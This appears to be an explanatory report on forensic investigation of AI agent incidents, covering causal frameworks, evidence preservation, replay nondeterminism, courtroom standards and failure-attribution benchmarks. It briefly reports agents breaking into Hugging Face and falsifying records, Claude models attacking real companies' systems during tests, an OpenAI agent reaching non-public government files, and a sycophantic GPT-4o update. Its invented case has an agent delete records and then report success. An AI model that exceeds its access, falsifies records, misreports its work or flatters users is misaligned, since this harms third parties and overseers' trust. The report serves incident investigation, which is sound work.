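# Investigating AI agent incidents: what research on model auditing and explanation can support

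## What an investigation of an AI agent has to establish

When an AI agent causes harm, investigators have to establish what it did, why it did it, and where the behaviour came from. This work is not yet an established profession. Investigators borrow from digital forensics, from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and from machine learning research mostly done for other purposes.

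An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns input text into useful output text. That output may include tool calls, which are commands to a browser, a database or an email account, for example. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out these commands. It also stores the agent's memory and assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and whatever has happened so far. After each tool call, the scaffold adds the result to the input and the model runs again, until the task ends.

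If someone saves it, the transcript of each run contains the inputs, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that many current models write before they answer or act.

### A shop loses 412 customers

Suppose a furniture shop is moving to a new customer database, and the office manager asks an agent to clear dead entries out of the old one before Friday. She ends her request by telling the agent to keep every customer who still has a warranty.

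At step 7, the agent reads a sample of the records, several of which have warranty dates in the future. At step 12, it queries the shop's warranty system for a list of customers under warranty, but the system times out. The scaffold should pass the error on to the model, but a bug makes it return an empty list instead. The model writes in its chain of thought that no customer is under warranty, so nothing needs protecting. At step 20, it deletes 2,300 records, 412 of which belong to customers with a live warranty. Its closing message to the manager reports a successful clean-up.

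The scaffold hid a timeout error, which looks like a bug that could be fixed in an afternoon, but fixing it might not have prevented the deletion. The model had the warranty dates from step 7 in its input the whole time, and an empty warranty list was suspicious for a shop that sells warranties. A proper error message might have stopped the deletion, or the model might have reasoned its way past the timeout too, with Friday approaching. The transcript doesn't show which would have happened, because it records only the run in which the error was hidden.

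So the investigator has more to find out than the bug:

1. What happened? Which records went, at which step, under whose password? And was it the agent at all? An employee or an intruder with the same login would leave a similar hole in the database.
2. Which component failed? The candidates are the model, the scaffold, the warranty system, the wording of the request, and the permission that let an office agent delete records in bulk.
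3. What moved the model to act? It may have misread an empty list. It may have had enough evidence that the list was wrong and carried on regardless. Or one of the customer records may have contained a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the agent will read.
4. Would it do so again, at another shop, under different wording, with more at stake?
5. How did training produce the tendency, if there is one?

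Different people need different findings from an investigation. An insurer might only need to know what happened and which component failed. The company that trained the model needs to know more, because many other customers are using the same model.

A model's general tendency may also not explain a particular incident. Suppose tests found that the model is careless about "keep this" instructions whenever a deadline is near. That would be useful to know, but the 412 records might still have been lost only because of the empty list. The factor that brought about a particular event is called its actual cause. Evidence that something tends to cause events of that kind is easy to present, wrongly, as evidence that it caused this one.

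### Where the questions come from

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) credits the name "AI forensics", meaning the forensic investigation *of* AI systems, to Baggili and Behzadan, who proposed it as a domain in 2019. (Much of the literature uses the same term for using AI to speed up ordinary digital forensics.) Baggili and Behzadan sketched areas such as model authentication, model identification and the forensics of malware in models. These areas would not help the furniture shop much, since it is presumably running the model it paid for. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly object that the sketch predates today's general-purpose models and contains little about the action traces that dominate current incidents.

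Schneider and Breitinger came closer to the shop's problem. They asked whether an AI system caused a specific event and, if so, what triggered the action. This roughly covers the first three questions on the list above. It leaves out recurrence and training, which have become pressing now that many agents use the same few models.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of causes. It starts from accident investigation. In aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, the supervision above it and the organisation above that. The system is based on the idea that an accident comes at the end of a chain of causes, so an investigator has to look beyond the pilot's mistake. The paper sets out a similar chain for agents, made up of three kinds of factor.

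System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. Ezell and colleagues list four: the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and cover how the user defined the task, what tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. They are the most immediate cause of the harm, but in this scheme they arise from the other two kinds of factor, so an explanation that stops at "the model misunderstood" is incomplete.

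The factors in the shop's case are fairly easy to classify. The scaffold's bug is a system factor. The timeout, the Friday deadline and the bulk-delete permission are contextual factors. The paper's list of tool problems includes both unavailable tools and agents with more access than the task needs. Taking an empty list to mean that nobody has a warranty is an error of understanding. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar but milder failure, in which a customer support agent sometimes cannot reach the order history because of a rate limit and so gives generic advice. They also cite a real case in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended changes that left the computer unusable.

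Sorting the factors is useful because each one suggests a remedy, often for a different party. If a prompt injection makes an agent send private data to a stranger, the developer can filter inputs better and the deployer can keep the agent off sites known for malicious text. Ezell and colleagues accept that the boundaries between categories are not always clear. For example, a reward function, the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps to find a fix.

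That rule is sensible for preventing the next accident but less useful for establishing what caused the last one. The framework produces hypotheses, as the paper states, and it produces at least five for the shop. Choosing among them takes evidence, which Ezell and colleagues group into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. They want developers and deployers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain it, because contributions are voluntary and companies have little reason to share something as sensitive as a chain of thought.

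### When the model itself is under suspicion

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A propensity is what a model tends to try to do, as opposed to what it can do. Misalignment is, roughly, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend.

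According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. Its questions fall into two groups. One concerns the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- which models took part, under what conditions, and with what safeguards running;
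- how the agent's reasoning changed over the course of the incident;
- whether the agent took active steps to deceive people;
- whether several instances of the model colluded;
- whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

The other group of questions concerns root causes. Did particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, reinforce the misbehaviour? Did the misbehaviour emerge suddenly? Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably deal with the cause?

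Several of these questions cannot be answered from logs, however complete. Only experiments can address whether an agent would have gone further, for example, because that depends on situations that did not arise. METR's list of the access investigators should have includes the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, and permission to interview staff. They should be able to run classifiers (here, a language model prompted with what to look for) over the training data to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the deepest investigations, METR would add ablations, which are experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation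 could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower early one could get basic facts out sooner.

This would be absurd for a furniture shop. The two frameworks have different aims, though. Ezell and colleagues start with a harm and look for everything that contributed to it. METR treats the incident as evidence of a tendency in the model and tries to find out how extensive that tendency is. The two approaches can therefore reach different conclusions about the same event, and both can be right. A trivial scaffold bug might have caused the shop's loss, while the finding that should worry the model's developer is its readiness to ignore the step 7 dates.

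How worrying an incident is depends on why the model acted, and people tend to judge that too quickly. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which calls this kind of follow-up work "model forensics", warns that a bad action alone does not show misalignment, because the model may have had benign reasons for it. It adds that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. That record is a reason to wait for evidence before concluding that a model is misaligned, but a more recent case suggests that benign explanations need evidence too. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had attacked real companies' systems during tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this benign explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models themselves wrote.

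### Audit and investigation

Most of the methods that could test such explanations were developed for auditing. An audit examines a model for possible problems, usually before release, without knowing whether there are any. A forensic investigation reconstructs one past event and its causes in a way that lets others challenge the findings. The investigator starts out knowing the outcome but not the cause.

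An auditor who finds nothing has to decide whether the model is sound or the search was poor. The investigator already knows something went wrong, because 412 records are missing, but has too many possible explanations. The scaffold bug, for example, is real and would be found within an hour. It is also embarrassing enough to be believable, and it would give everyone a reason to stop looking. A method that can find a fault is enough for an auditor, but it may only give the investigator one more possible explanation.

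The standard of proof differs as well. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define AI forensics by three conditions: it happens after an incident, its findings must withstand an outside challenge, and the investigator seldom controls the whole system. To withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, the evidence must be intact, the analysis reproducible and the chain of custody documented. They also distinguish forensics from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, arguing that interpretability techniques usually explain behaviour in general and were not designed to reconstruct a specific past event. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, since a developer that investigates its own model will use whatever tools its auditors already have. But an investigator who uses those tools still has to link their general findings to what happened at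 step 20.

### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their whole account around access, and distinguish three levels.

White-box access includes the model's weights and training data, along with the configuration and software that produced the model. The company that made the model usually has this access. Grey-box access includes logs and other deployment records, such as prompts, tool-call traces, the scaffold's settings and the documents the agent could retrieve, but not the model's internals. A business that runs an agent on someone else's model normally has grey-box access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common situation. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe. A regulator who arrives after the event has black-box access and depends on the other parties for anything more.

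Their running example, also invented, is a financial advice agent that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm can compare logs with prompts and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The regulator sees harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from experiments on the system's behaviour or on a substitute model, so its conclusion deserves less confidence.

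Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the levels idealised, and the furniture shop case shows why. In their scheme, a white-box investigator can collect everything, including deployment records. But the developer in the shop's case might have all the weights and training data and still never see the timeout, because it is recorded in the log of the shop's own warranty system. METR's list doesn't fit the levels any better. An outside team that can run the model, read the transcripts, question the staff and apply a classifier to the training data can do much of what white-box access is for, without having the weights.

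Even the fullest access does not guarantee an answer, especially about training. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination (quoted by Ezell and colleagues). Anthropic searched its own training for the source of the faulty reasoning in its 2026 incidents and could not identify a single root cause.

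The parties with the best access also have the most to lose from the findings. The large AI companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to give outsiders access. In October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to host outside evaluators, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators can see, which risks they examine and how much of it the public learns.

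## Preserving the evidence: logs, model versions and standards of proof

Much of the evidence about an agent's run disappears within seconds, and most of the rest survives only if someone had already set up the software to keep it. Digital forensics has a long-standing rule for this situation. RFC 3227, a set of guidelines from 2002, tells investigators to collect the contents of a computer's processor and memory before they turn to its disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most stable:

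1. Accelerator memory. Accelerators are the chips that run the model, and their memory holds the numbers it computes while processing a request. The next request may overwrite them, so recovery usually depends on monitoring tools that someone installed before the incident.
2. The assembled context window, which is the full text that the scaffold gave the model. Unless the server logs it, it usually vanishes when the request ends.
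3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the server and the scaffold.
5. Server logs. These are easy to collect if they exist, but often nobody switched them on.
6. The retrieval store, a collection of documents that the agent can search. It changes whenever someone adds or removes a document, so a copy shows only one moment.
7. The agent's saved tool calls and its memory.
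8. The model's weights, including copies saved during training.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer made the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a pattern they call the volatility reachability inversion. Evidence at the top of the list is available after an incident only if someone was already recording it. The evidence at the bottom will probably still exist in a year and is often the best evidence of where a behaviour came from, but it usually stays with the company that trained the model, so the injured party often cannot get it.

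This is most convincing for causes that lie in training. The furniture shop's scaffold bug, however, left traces in the warranty system's log and in the transcript, and the shop may well own both. These records last only as long as the shop's software keeps them, which could be a much shorter time than their place in the list suggests.

### A process for each level of access

The order of volatility is one part of a larger process model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into four phases and describe what each phase can achieve at each of the three levels of access.

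| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and training records, plus deployment records | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool calls, scaffold settings | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Sign the files and record the model's lineage | Take dated copies of whatever keeps changing | Keep dated transcripts and the reported model version |
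| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training examples, compare weights, examine the model's internal activity | Match logs against each other, replay the parts within reach | Test the system's behaviour, or build a substitute model |
| Reporting | A causal account that others can reproduce | A partial reconstruction, with probabilities | Findings about behaviour, at low confidence |

In the invented case of the financial advice agent, the developer traces the bad advice to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The advisory firm shows that a suspect document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator's finding has low confidence, partly because the developer has already updated the model.

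High confidence seems too optimistic for the developer, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn in the same paper that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. They say investigators should treat the results as indicators of a cause, not proof. They also call the whole workflow unvalidated. Nobody has tried it on a body of real investigations, and some steps, especially preservation with black-box access, depend on techniques the field has not yet developed.

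### What one agent leaves on disk

There is better evidence about what an investigator can collect with access to the computer the agent runs on. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and can send emails, control a browser and run commands.

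Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, had it perform one action after another, and copied the whole disk after each. They compared successive copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted, and read the source code to find where the program might store data. They sorted the traces into five classes: the model's reasoning, the agent's identity and settings, its accumulated knowledge, its communications, and its actions.

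The most detailed trace was OpenClaw's session transcript, which includes any reasoning the provider returned. An identifier links each tool call to its result, which has a timestamp and an error flag. When a conversation is deleted, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file and removes it from an index, so the file still exists.

A file like this would show most of what the furniture shop's agent did at step 12, but it might not reveal the timeout. The shop's scaffold turned the error into an ordinary empty list, so the error flag would probably not indicate a problem. The investigator would still need the warranty system's own log.

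OpenClaw's records also have serious gaps. OpenClaw does not store the context window as the model received it, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from memory files, settings and backups, any of which may have changed since. If the user edited one of those files by hand, the transcript will not show the edit. Gruber and Hilgert report that the recorded reasoning is also incomplete for current Claude and Gemini models, because the providers return only a summary of the chain of thought.

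Even a complete transcript can mislead someone who doesn't know the software. OpenClaw can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and the main agent's instructions then appear in the subagent's transcript under the label "user". An investigator who took the label literally would attribute the agent's instructions to a person.

Investigators can check the transcript against separate runtime logs. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours, typically when it next starts up, so the evidence of tampering may be lost after a day.

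That is very short compared with how long some incidents take to surface. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recounts how an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia did not hear about it until 10 September, twelve weeks later. A written policy of minimal access does not prove that a particular agent had minimal access on the day. The piece argues that organisations should record, for each action, the permissions in force, the version of the policy that allowed it, and the material the agent had taken in beforehand.

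The OpenClaw study covers one version of a fast-changing product on one operating system, so its list of file locations may soon be out of date. The five classes of trace should last longer. Gruber and Hilgert checked them against published studies of two other systems, and every AI-specific trace fitted. One of those systems was AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. Earlier researchers had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions from it, partly because its developers had retired its runtime logging. What an investigator can recover therefore depends heavily on decisions the software maker took before the incident.

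### Recovering a model from memory

An earlier line of research had looked for the model itself in the computer's working memory, which Gruber and Hilgert did not examine. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) concerns devices such as cars, whose models may keep learning after sale. The copy inside the device can then differ from every copy the manufacturer holds.

The tool takes snapshots of a machine's main memory and graphics-chip memory. It finds the data structure that represents the model, uses it to locate the weights, and rebuilds a working copy on the investigator's computer. It recovered all 30 models in the evaluation.

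Oygenblik and colleagues simulated an investigation into a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They produced 24 versions of two types of image classifier, each with a backdoor that made it more likely to classify an image as a speed limit sign if the image carried a certain mark. A black-box test ran for roughly two days on each version and missed every backdoor. A white-box test on the recovered models took about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours for recovery. It found every backdoor and raised four false alarms, two about stop signs and two about image backgrounds.

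Some of the backdoors hardly worked, and in one version the mark worked only 1.3 percent of the time. Finding a backdoor in the car's model would therefore not show that the backdoor caused the crash. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that the investigator also search the nearby roads for a sign bearing the mark.

Their largest model had about 94 million weights. The models behind leading agents are far larger and run across many chips in a provider's data centre, where a customer like the furniture shop cannot capture memory. Memory capture is more practical when the model runs on a local computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes live memory captures, made during chats with models on Windows and Linux machines because a user's prompts may never be written to disk.

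### Why a faithful replay can differ

Even with the exact context window from step 12, the same model and the same settings, an investigator who runs the model again may get a different answer.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

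Giving a model the same request again often doesn't reproduce its original answer, even at temperature zero. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

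The cause was other traffic on the server. To save time, servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers came out identical, though the model ran more slowly.

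Hardware can have a similar effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed the number and type of chips and the batch size, and the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9 percent, again without any deliberate randomness.

Agents add more sources of variation because their inputs can change between runs. A document may no longer be in the retrieval store, or the warranty system may respond faster than it did during the incident. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. Its reasoning and choice of tools varied, although the researchers did not measure how often. Settings files and folder layouts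 stayed the same from run to run.

Small chances of a different result at each step add up over a long run. If each of 20 steps had a 97 percent chance of coming out the same way, independently of the others, the whole run would repeat only about 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰). A single rerun of the shop's agent therefore proves little, whether or not it ends in a deletion, and the record of the original run remains the evidence for what happened.

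### Whether it is still the same model

Investigators who replay an incident also assume that the model they are testing is the one that did the damage. A provider can update or withdraw a model without telling its customers, and someone with black-box access usually cannot check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field needs, but still lacks, what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it.

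Statistical tests are a partial substitute. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected several answers to each of a set of prompts from a reference copy of a model and from the suspect service, then tested whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. Of the 31 commercial services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

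The furniture shop would struggle to use this test. Anyone can download Llama's weights as a reference, but for a closed model the shop would need a set of answers from before the incident, which it had no reason to collect. Finding a difference would not show what had changed. The provider might only have compressed the weights to save memory, with no effect on how the agent treats warranties. Finding no difference would be weak evidence, because a rare behaviour may not show up in a few hundred answers to unrelated prompts.

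### What a court would ask

Once investigators have collected evidence, they have to show that nobody has altered it. The standard procedure works well enough for files that do not change, such as a saved transcript or a set of weights. The investigator computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, then stores the file securely and logs every transfer. A retrieval store or an agent's memory can keep changing, so the best available evidence is a dated copy, which shows its state when it was copied and not necessarily when the harm occurred.

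A hash can also reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was computed. It cannot show that a log was accurate to begin with, which is a concern when the agent can edit files on the same machine. The Hugging Face case involved falsified records.

Intact evidence still needs a reliable method of interpretation. In US federal courts, an expert who testified about why the agent deleted the records would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It requires testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that help a judge to decide:

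- Can others test the method, and have they?
- Has it been through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential rate of error?
- Are there standards that control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

The error rate is probably the hardest of these for anyone investigating an agent. Oygenblik and colleagues can give one for their white-box test, which missed none of 24 planted backdoors and raised four false alarms. But they measured it on small image classifiers, so it is almost no guide to how often an expert would be wrong about why a language model deleted customers.

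A proposed addition, Rule 707, would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that amounts to an expert opinion when a party offers it without an expert. A plain record of tool calls would presumably fall outside the rule. But the rule might well apply if the shop's lawyer asked a second model to read the transcript and submitted that model's conclusion about the cause.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has poor prospects. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections to the published draft. Some critics feared it would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, while others thought it too narrow because it covers only evidence whose AI origin the party admits. In May 2026, the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to advance the rule and revised the draft for further study.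 According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away.

Expert panels on 15 October did not resolve the difficulties. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

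The note attached to the revised draft is still a useful guide to what judges may want to know about AI tools. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests asking whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate could outweigh the lack of explanation. An investigator who used a hosted model to analyse transcripts would struggle to reproduce the results if the provider had since replaced the model.

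### Which records the law requires

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with whether the records will exist at all. Four of its articles matter here, and all four concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. In the Act's 2024 text:

- Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
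- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must also inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and to investigate. They may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before they have informed the authorities.

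Six months of logs would have covered the twelve-week delay in the Australian case. The Act is less helpful on model versions because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, it points towards attestation without defining a mechanism for it.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules a few days before that. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it also covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates.

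An agent that tidies a furniture shop's customer database would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to keep its logs, even after 2028.

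## Finding the step where an agent run went wrong

Once investigators have a transcript, they have to find the point where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. Many systems divide a task among several agents, so researchers usually want to identify both the step that made the run fail and the agent that took it. Most try to automate this by giving the transcript to a language model, which they call a judge.

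The step they are looking for is the "decisive" step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use the standard definition, which is the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. The responsible agent is whichever one took that step. For a failed run, the decisive step t* is:

t* = min { t : step t is an error, and correcting it turns failure into success }

### Two corrections and one decisive step

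Suppose the furniture shop uses two agents to arrange deliveries. A stock agent finds out when goods will reach the warehouse, and a booking agent hires the van. A customer has ordered a sofa.

1. The stock agent opens the supplier's page, which says the sofa will arrive on 14 March.
2. The stock agent tells the booking agent that it will arrive on 12 March.
3. The booking agent opens the customer's order, where a note gives the date as 14 March.
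4. The booking agent hires a non-refundable van for 13 March.
5. The booking agent emails the customer to confirm.

The van turns up on 13 March and there is no sofa to put in it.

If the stock agent had passed on the right date at step 2, the booking agent would have hired a van for later in the week. The delivery would also have gone well if step 2 had stayed wrong but the booking agent had noticed the conflicting note and checked before step 4. Correcting step 5 would have been too late, because the shop had already paid for the van. Steps 1 and 3 contain no errors. Steps 2 and 4 both qualify, but only the earlier one counts under the definition, so step 2 is decisive and the stock agent is responsible.

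That answer comes from a tie-breaking rule. The booking agent had the correct date in its input and ignored it, but under the definition it bears no responsibility. To prevent a repeat, the shop might do better to make the booking agent compare dates, since that would catch bad information from any source.

The definition also depends on the result of an experiment that nobody has run. If the booking agent got dates wrong on its own one time in ten, correcting step 2 would lead to a successful delivery only nine times in ten, and someone would have to decide whether that is enough to make step 2 decisive. If the stock agent had also reserved the wrong sofa at step 1, no single correction would make the delivery succeed, so the run would have no decisive step despite containing three errors. Theories of actual causation deal with cases like this, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent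 Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that many attribution datasets assume one clear root cause.

Sometimes no agent is at fault. In the shop's database case, the scaffold turned a timeout into an empty list, and a judge that has to name an agent and a step will name the model that accepted the list as the query's result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out the environment and the scoring software before they blame the agent. For coding agents, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) lists ambiguous specifications, unreliable tests and broken environments as task defects that can look like agent failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of the 100 failed runs collected for annotation because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure, but an incident investigator still has to explain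 such cases.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers faults of this kind, including unreachable tools, corrupted responses and bypassed guardrails. The researchers checked that each fault left a recognisable signal in the trace by comparing the trace with a fault-free run of the same task, which the shop does not have.

### How the benchmarks work

The most widely used benchmark is Who&When, released in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes its 184 failed runs on general-purpose tasks. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles teams of agents automatically, built the teams behind 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. Over several rounds, human experts agreed on the decisive step and the responsible agent. In the original tests, judges found the exact step in 25.5 percent of the automatically assembled teams' runs and 8.8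 percent of Magentic-One's.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four annotators with software experience mark every error they could find in 148 agent traces, rather than assume a single cause. The agents were answering research questions or fixing software bugs. The annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per trace, ranging from invented facts and misread tool results to rate limits. Annotating and checking each trace took almost two hours.

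To score on TRAIL's joint measure, a judge has to get both the location and the type of an error right. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18 percent on the research traces and 5 percent on the software traces. On location alone, it scored 55 and 24 percent. Three of the eight models could not process the full software traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the task was in 2025 than of what a judge could do now.

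MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (2025), classifies failures but doesn't identify the step where they happened. Its 14 failure modes, grouped into three categories, include disobeying the task specification and ignoring another agent's input. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST was developed from systems whose agents share a workspace, so it has no matching modes for some failures that arise when agents work for different people and keep information private.

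### How often people agree

Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces with MAST reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fifteen traces is a small sample, and other teams have found agreement harder to reach. Annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because they interpreted the finer categories differently. Those for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) took five rounds to reach 0.85.

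TRAIL instead reports that reviewers changed between 5 and 6 percent of the trace segments they checked, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But a reviewer who can see an existing label may be inclined to leave it alone, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than two people reaching the same label separately.

Annotators seem to agree less about the decisive step as runs get longer. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each of 486 failures. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs that averaged 120. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 74 percent of 536 cases, and at least two did so in 96 percent. The disagreement in the other 26 percent makes it awkward for a benchmark to accept only one answer. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions two newer benchmarks that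 try to deal with this. MP-Bench studies ambiguous attributions, and LongRCA studies root causes in long runs.

### Reading all at once, step by step or by halves

Who&When introduced three ways of using a judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole transcript and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. It can see the consequences of each mistake, but it has to pick one step out of a very long text.

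A step-by-step judge starts at the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just happened. It stops at the first step it flags, without checking whether a later step would have repaired the damage. Even a small error rate adds up over many steps. If the judge wrongly stops at 5 percent of the steps before the decisive error, it has only a 38 percent chance (0.95¹⁹) of reaching an error at step 20.

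With binary search, the judge decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. A 20-step run takes four or five decisions. If an early decision is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half and misses the error.

Deng and colleagues reran these methods with three models from 2026 and compared them with their own method, DeFA. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three models, in percent. The last column gives scores on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of runs with deliberately inserted errors.

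| Method | Agent, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When | Within three steps, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5 | 14.7–17.9 | 60.9–72.8 | 68.3–71.7 |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7 | 22.3–27.2 | 59.2–60.9 | 66.0–71.7 |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1 | 31.5–37.5 | 60.9–64.7 | 64.3–70.3 |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3 | 48.9–52.7 | 69.0–71.7 | 76.3–80.3 |

On Who&When, reading the whole run at once was fairly good for finding the responsible agent and the approximate step, but poor for finding the exact step. With all three models, binary search found the exact step more often than the other two original methods on Who&When, but it had no such lead on Who&When Pro.

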